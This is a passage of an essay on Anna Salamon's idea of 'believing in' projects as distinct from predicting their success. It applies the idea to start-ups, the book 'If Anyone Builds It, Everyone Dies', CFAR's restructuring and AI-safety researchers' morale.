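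The test's weakness is that listeners can't see the process. In practice the CEO has to apply it, and a CEO who has come to believe in the 90% will pass easily. Salamon claims only that the distinction is crisp "in principle".

She guesses that LessWrong users, effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can) and "nerds" in general are often too harsh on people who are honestly believing in something and too lax on people who are deceiving others. They start from a rule such as never describing your start-up more favourably than a reasonable outsider would. Many of them can tell that this rule forbids something useful, but not exactly what, so they relax their rule against deception in general. She gives no cases, but her later comments mention start-up founders on LessWrong who said they were deliberately holding false beliefs about their chances. Some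 readers told them not to be clever, and others defended them. Salamon thinks the founders were right to want a detailed target that people could coordinate around, but could have had one without any false predictions.

### Sentences that sound like information

Salamon had addressed a related problem two years earlier in *Narrative Syncing* (2022), which uses that term for sentences whose main purpose is to agree with other people on how "we" think or talk about something. A child can say "The sand is lava; if you touch it you die" to announce the rules of a game, and someone setting up a new colloquium can say "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" in much the same way, without either of them misleading anyone.

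Problems arise when people mistake a statement of commitment for information. Salamon describes a composite participant, Alec, at a programme on AI risk for computer scientists. He asks which careers would help. When she says honestly that she isn't sure and explains why, he gets frustrated. When she gives him a simple list, he is satisfied and she feels "vaguely dirty". She came to think that Alec was really asking which careers would make the group see him as a committed member. If she did it again, she would tell him that the group tries not to have an approved answer, and she would share her own views while saying that they might change.

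Salamon identified two harms. People change their beliefs because of a sentence they would have discounted had they known its purpose. And once a group settles on what "we say around here", its members feel pressure to keep contrary observations to themselves. A commenter on *Narrative Syncing* proposed this pressure as the main way to recognise narrative syncing. The commenter had talked to several CEOs, who often said they had felt pressure to hold or state beliefs that would give their group a positive vision, and had found this difficult.

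This gives employees evidence that the transparency test doesn't. They can't see how the CEO came to say "We will win", but they can see what happens when a colleague asks for the odds. If the CEO answers "about 30%" and carries on, the slogan is doing little harm. If the colleague is told off for disloyalty, the slogan is being used as a forecast that nobody is allowed to question.

*Narrative Syncing* also left open how to treat sentences that partly make themselves true. For example, when Salamon told herself that she'd like to finish the post before going to sleep, she then wanted to finish it more. She later answered this question with the three-hour email. She has since said that her 2022 concept described the outward behaviour but missed the earnest purpose behind it. She still wants a word for insincere "believing in", as "lying" is the word for insincere prediction.

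### Self-deception, nonsense and delusion

One reviewer wasn't persuaded by the email. They thought telling yourself "I'll get this done in three hours" was "boring old motivated cognition", a half-aware self-deception that may work but tampers with your beliefs to get a result. Salamon can reply that the writer hasn't tampered with their beliefs if they would still bet on ten hours. That is a good answer for someone who really would make that bet, but the 1994 students apparently wouldn't have, since they were 74% confident in dates that they mostly missed. A simple safeguard is to write down both the target and the forecast before starting, and check the forecasts later.

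A friend complained that Salamon hadn't said clearly enough that a lot of nonsense passes for belief, and she conceded the point. She wrote that some of it is meant to mislead the speaker, some is meant to deceive others, and much of it is simple error. But she argued that people will keep believing in things whether or not anyone can explain the practice well. If the only rule they are given is that beliefs must be accurate predictions, they will sense that it leaves out something real and won't fully adopt it, so the deceptions will survive along with the useful part. She also clarified that a CEO is basically lying when their behaviour is designed to get more work or money out of allies than they would volunteer if they understood it.

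Another reviewer at first found the essay "quite dangerous". The reviewer relied on a circle of people who thought for themselves and shared what they saw, and expected the new idea to disrupt that. This is the second harm from *Narrative Syncing*, where people rally behind projects when they should be reporting observations. Almost two years later, the reviewer was using the concept often and found it helpful, especially for talking to friends. For instance, if a friend says he's going to take up exercise, the reviewer might invite him for a run without predicting that he'll keep it up.

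But the same reviewer praised another friend, who runs large projects, saying that a project is more achievable than his comrades think "because he has delusion on his side". The reviewer also called this "non-epistemic believing in", which is hard to reconcile with delusion. If the friend knows the odds and pushes on, he isn't deluded. If he has the odds wrong, he is doing what Salamon says is unnecessary, although his colleagues aren't deceived, since they generally know that it won't be easy. The reviewer's story doesn't rule out that he may work harder because he is wrong. It also shows how easily even a sympathetic reader can confuse believing in a project with being deluded about its odds.

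### The band that says it is certain

The *little echo* thread opened with Yudkowsky's maxim "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." One participant described a case where false certainty might be useful. Some friends are thinking of starting a band, and each thinks it is worth the effort if it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Privately, they put the chance at about 70% if everyone stays and near zero if anyone leaves. Their estimates will fluctuate, so somebody's will probably fall below 50% at some point, and that person will quit. Knowing this, the others may never start.

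If each of the band's four members has an independent 90% chance of staying, the band's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%, and they shouldn't bother. If each has a 95% chance of staying, it is 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or about 57%, and they should. The participant suggested that members could supply this small amount of extra trust by saying "I'm certain we'll succeed". Anyone who says that and then quits has to admit to being wrong and loses face, so the claim works as a pledge even if everybody suspects exaggeration.

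This could pass the transparency test within the band. If all four members know that "certain" means "I'd be embarrassed to leave", seeing the process changes nothing. It fails with anyone who takes the word literally, such as an aunt who lends them money for amplifiers. The participant also saw a risk that all the members might privately conclude that the band wasn't worth it, but keep rehearsing for nothing because each thought that saying so would be a betrayal.

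Another participant replied that the friends should work on the actual problem of keeping everyone's confidence above 50%. If they aren't sure they can, they should consider whether it's worth trying anyway, and if the odds still don't justify it, they shouldn't start the band. This participant also suggested assurance contracts, which Kickstarter uses. Each member could agree to stay for a year if the other three agree too, with a penalty for leaving. That raises the chance of everyone staying the same way the boast does, and the members can tell each other and the aunt that they think the chance is 70%.

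## Motivation and hope among people working on AI risk

Salamon mentions AI only in passing in *Believing In*, when she remarks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked better once it had only alignment research to do. But many of her readers work on AI risk, and some expect a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. At least one has used her idea to explain how he can do both. Salamon has used it to explain why staff at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) may now cope better with criticism.

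### Backing a book at long odds

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI capable enough to defeat humanity, with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, so the world should stop trying to build one. Some people on LessWrong complained that the title was exaggerated or overconfident. Raemon (2025) defended it in *The title is reasonable* and added, "I, personally, believe in this book."

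He is less sure of its claim than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He gives a 60% chance that everyone would die if someone built such an AI, and an 80% chance that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic. The gap covers futures in which some people survive but the outcome is still terrible. For example, an AI might keep people as pets after changing them as much as people changed wolves to get dogs. He attributes the remaining 20% to luck and the possibility that his model is wrong.

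In a footnote citing Salamon, Raemon explained that believing in something means giving it enough of a chance of working, perhaps 20%, that it seems worth investing in substantially and coordinating around. It doesn't require thinking that it will probably work. He put a question mark after the figure, which is a rough threshold for any project. He gave no separate forecast for the book, and the figure is unrelated to the 20% left over from his forecast about AI.

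The grim forecast is compatible with the hope because his 60% and 80% assume that someone builds the AI, and the book is an attempt to prevent that. Suppose the book has a 20% chance of succeeding, and the chance that someone builds the AI is 90% if it fails and 50% if it succeeds. These numbers are invented, apart from the 20%. Using his 80%, the chance of catastrophe without the book is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. With the book, the chance that someone builds the AI falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 66%. Someone who accepts these figures still expects a catastrophe but has a very good reason to promote the book. They would have less reason to promote it if they thought superintelligence was safer.

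So the case depends on whether the book can change anything, and Raemon's evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. The number of endorsements from national security figures surprised him, and some senators seemed to be raising existential risk on their own initiative. He also showed the book's website to a friend near Washington who had worked for something like a think tank. He expected the friend to find it embarrassing, but the friend looked worried and they had a matter-of-fact conversation about it. These anecdotes suggest that the book could get a hearing, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would then agree to stop.

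His other reason is that nothing else the AI safety community has produced seems adequate to him. That matters to someone choosing where to put their effort, since a project with a 20% chance of success can be the best one available, but it isn't evidence that the book will work. He wrote that the book gave him more hope than anything else had in the past few years.

He also thought that half-hearted attempts to change what politicians and the public consider sayable fail, and that people have to commit fully, "with conviction and style". If he is right, a supporter who makes half the effort will get less than half the effect, and supporters who keep mentioning their doubts might weaken the project.

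### Endorsing the book and doubting its title

*The title is reasonable* ended with a plea to buy the book and tell friends about it. Raemon asked readers to disagree where appropriate, but not to criticize the book for pedantic reasons or awkwardly distance themselves from it unless the disagreement really mattered. He added that he had written this at five in the morning and didn't fully stand by the wording.

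A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that this blurred the line between endorsing a cause and agreeing with a claim. Nesov was willing to support causes associated with false claims, but not to tone down the disagreement, because small errors add up and people should keep track of them even when each one seems unimportant. Nesov thought nobody should feel pressure to keep quiet if they found the book's claim unreasonable or its arguments unconvincing. The title made this harder, because anyone recommending the book either had to add a caveat or seemed to affirm that everyone would die. Nesov preferred to shorten it to "IABI", leaving off the last two words.

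Raemon replied that he had been unhappy with the paragraph and had considered cutting it. Nesov answered that the rest of the post gave the same impression. Nesov's criticism of the plea is fair, though elsewhere in the post Raemon did what Nesov wanted. He gave his own figure of 60% alongside his endorsement, and said it would be great if someone who thought "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" argued for that in public.

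Neel Nanda, who studies what goes on inside AI models, guessed that the book was net good even though he disagreed with what he took to be its forecast. He had not finished the book, but thought it was defending a probability of death above 98%, which he found unreasonable for something so complex and uncertain. He thought a claim of more than 20% would be highly defensible, and enough for many of the book's conclusions. Under the invented numbers above, but with only a 20% chance of everyone dying once someone builds the AI, the book would still lower the overall chance from 18% to 16.4%. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 128 million lives.

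Another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had almost the opposite combination. He agreed with large parts of the book and thought an AI takeover would probably kill most people, but he wasn't promoting it, mainly because he doubted that making Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as representatives of the movement would help. That is a judgement about whether the book was worth investing in, and he could hold it whatever he thought of the title. He did think the title had a drawback, though. To endorse the book with integrity, he would have to say where he disagreed, and the more often potential allies have to do that, the harder it is for them to join.

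Soares saw the pressure coming from the other direction. He found it surprising and sad that so many people in the community were explaining why they couldn't promote the book, when they could have said that the situation was insane and that the world should stop. He thought they were saying where they disagreed with his forecast and leaving out a commitment they shared with him. Another commenter, Drake Thomas, gave an innocent explanation. He concentrates on what his listeners get wrong, so he argues on LessWrong that there is some chance of things turning out all right, and among people who simply think AI is cool he argues that it is extremely dangerous.

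*The title is reasonable* drew more than a hundred comments, including some from well-known researchers who called the book overconfident. The plea didn't silence them, but the thread doesn't show how many others kept quiet. The pressure may also be greater in an organisation that pays its members, where a doubter has more to lose.

Raemon pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares literally believe their title, so they aren't exaggerating. In the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is holding a vial of poison. The friend might survive, but knowing why you shouted gives them no reason to drink, so the warning passes the transparency test. Raemon thought a title like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" might have brought in more supporters, but he noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had already spent about eight years toning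 themselves down, with results they considered disastrous.

### CFAR without the emergency

Three months later, Salamon described how she was using her distinction inside an organisation. She used to claim that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way. When someone argued in public for doing things differently, she thought she had to change course, refute them, or prevent such arguments next time, for instance by withholding information. Between 2014 and 2020 she would "freak out" whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR. She believed many staff would lose morale if even a small vocal minority said they were doing it wrong.

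They had reason to be fragile. Many were working more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon was scared about AI risk all the time. An instructor who gives up their evenings because they think it's the best way to help save the world loses that reason if they hear a good argument that it isn't.

Salamon writes that the staff now keep their shared working premises separate from their forecasts and from claims about what is objectively best. For example, an instructor could design a workshop around the premise that a new class will help people, and still tell a donor that the class may well fail. A critic can be right that another organisation does more good per dollar without giving the instructor any reason to stop.

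Salamon thinks morale is steadier "perhaps partly" as a result. She also thinks it helps that CFAR is now an experiment that each of them wants to try. The change in working hours may also have helped. Most instructors used to work full time, and now all of them are very part-time. She made that change partly so that they wouldn't depend on CFAR for income or meaning, and could consider closing it without fear. Someone with another job and other friends can more easily ignore a hostile comment, whatever they think about beliefs. Because all three changes happened together and we have only her impression of the result, we can't tell how much the distinction contributed.

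CFAR has also stopped asking people to make sacrifices on the grounds that doing so will somehow help with AI risk. Salamon used to judge workshop guests largely by whether they might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the community's culture, and she was too tired to take much interest in their other skills. She now wants staff and guests to be able to see for themselves, in the near or medium term, whether taking part is good for them.

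One of her reasons is that people learn less when they act on someone else's reasoning. A chess player who loses by following their own judgement finds out what was wrong with it, but learns less from losing with moves a friend recommended. Likewise, an instructor who works to exhaustion because someone else says it will pay off in the distant future can't find out whether that was a mistake. Another reason is that people who practise deferring to such claims become easier for a cult leader to exploit, and she says she speaks from experience. She also worries that if people give time and money without seeing any good come of it, CFAR will breed "parasitic memes", ideas and habits that use up that energy without replenishing it.

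Salamon therefore wants whoever looks after a resource, such as volunteers' time, to feel hope before spending it on a small experiment and conviction before spending it on a large scale. This makes her 2024 account more cautious than Raemon's. His threshold of about 20% is enough for substantial investment, while she would probably want more than that before asking people to reorganise their lives. The two views are compatible in practice, since he was asking most readers only to buy a book.

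Duncan Sabien, who worked for CFAR from 2015 to 2019, opposed the restart. He was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. Salamon reports that heublicly spoke against CFAR "in strong terms", and that several old friends and colleagues privately doubted that the workshops should resume. Most people she heard from were enthusiastic, including two former instructors who said so publicly. She mentioned the opposition in her fundraising appeal partly to be honest, and partly to show that CFAR could now work on something while some people disagreed with it. She thinks too many institutions respond to a serious public objection by silencing the critic or dropping the project.

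This is better than withholding information. But staff who can carry on cheerfully despite criticism may do so even when the criticism is correct. Separating premises from forecasts helps only if people still use the forecasts to decide whether to continue the project. Salamon reviews her principles every three months and says she will close CFAR if it can't live up to the central one. She also plans to close it if it can't cover its costs without returning to its old appeals to donors. In 2024 she hadn't said how much bad news should end a commitment. These plans are at least a practical answer for one organisation.

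CFAR's old appeals to donors had worked. Between 2012 and 2020, most of its donations came from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI. In late 2025, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and was trying to raise $125,000, or ideally $200,000. It expected to run about four main workshops in 2026 and to lose money on them. Salamon said she was wary of donors looking for a verified way to turn dollars into saved lives, and hoped for people who were personally rooting for the project. This is close to asking for Kickstarter backers. CFAR later reported that it had missed its fundraising goal but had used the donations to pay staff working on new workshops, one in January 2026 and the next in September. Its financial trouble is unsurprising after it gave up its best-tested argument for donating, although Salamon doesn't say why the appeal fell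 short.

Salamon is still interested in AI risk. She wrote that her own motives for working on CFAR "do and don't relate to AI safety", and promised a separate post about them within about a day. She hoped that a habit of checking whether your work produces results you feel good about might make the community less inclined to help AI companies, but called this "only a hope".

### Hope as a working premise

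In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that hope, in its fuller form, involves acting as if something you want will happen, or has a good chance of happening, when your evidence may be less encouraging. Precaution is acting as if something you fear will happen. Salamon's essay doesn't mention Pettit's account, but by his standard she is hoping when she writes her email as if it will take three hours while forecasting ten. The couple who order 100 chairs for an expected 80 guests are taking a precaution.

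Pettit thought such hope could be rational because it keeps people from losing heart whenever the evidence gets worse. That could have helped CFAR's old staff, who could hardly have carried out a year-long plan if their resolve rose and fell with each online discussion. Raemon doesn't need an optimistic premise to decide that the book is worth backing, because odds of 20% are enough. But he might need one later to do the work. Someone drafting a treaty to halt superintelligence, for example, has to write the clauses as if governments will sign it, even if they think governments probably won't.

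In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), a post that also links to Salamon's essay, the consultancy AE Studio took a different approach to despair. It reported that most alignment researchers in its survey thought the field was not on track to succeed. It described burnout as a loop in which people realise that their efforts aren't visibly helping, find it harder to keep going, and so get even less done. It recommended working on a smaller part of the problem where they can see results, and treating customers' opinions as feedback. It said founders should be deliberately optimistic that they will get up tomorrow and have different ideas, without becoming attached to what they are trying today.

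This shifts the optimism from the project to the founder. A founder can accept, as AE Studio does, that most such companies will fail and still be confident of making another attempt. That confidence is partly self-fulfilling, like Demski's steam. But AE Studio conceded that customers' opinions put an extra layer between founders and their real goal. A company that checks chatbots for rude answers could have happy customers and staff while doing nothing about the loss of human control. Visible results improve morale even if they are the wrong results, so a founder still needs a separate forecast of whether the work reduces the risk.

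Other posts that link to *Believing In* include a March 2024 post on whether "AI control" is a useful way to think about AI risk, and *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, from December 2025. A link shows only that the writer thought the essay was relevant. Few people have reported that it changed what they do.

When Ben Pace nominated *Believing In* for LessWrong's review of the posts of 2024, he wrote that it had possibly influenced him more than any other post of that year and that he thought about it many times a month. Until he read it, he had assumed that people talking about what they believed in were just failing to have accurate beliefs. The essay helped him notice things he believed in but had not allowed himself to notice, which gave him "a major boost" in motivation to do what he finds meaningful. He doesn't say whether this included work on AI risk. He gave the essay a score of +9.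 The reviewer who had once found it dangerous gave it +4. The one who suspected the concept reduced to a prediction and a declaration expected to give the essay between 1 and 4, saying that it hadn't changed much for them.

According to *Voting results for the 2024 review*, members nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 363 people voted to choose 50 for display. In January 2026, the post *Deeper Reviews for the top 15* linked to Salamon's essay, so the essay was probably among the leading candidates at that stage.

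Salamon reviewed the essay too. She still agreed with basically all of it, though she suspected it could be put more clearly. She now emphasised a point she had only touched on before. People have to find good hypotheses, and the energy for creative projects, among far more possibilities than they could ever examine. She thinks they somehow do this better if they care what happens, hope for things and let themselves have visions than if they try to stay detached from everything. While writing, she remembered that one of her favourite books, *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, also discusses how caring helps people find hypotheses.

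On this view, caring plays a part in finding out what is true, which is a stronger claim than that commitment and prediction can coexist. It seems plausible, since a researcher who badly wants a method for detecting deceptive AI to work will probably think of more ways to fix it than a colleague who doesn't mind either way. But they are also more likely to see success in an ambiguous result. They could choose which ideas to test based on hope, but write down before each test what result would count as failure.
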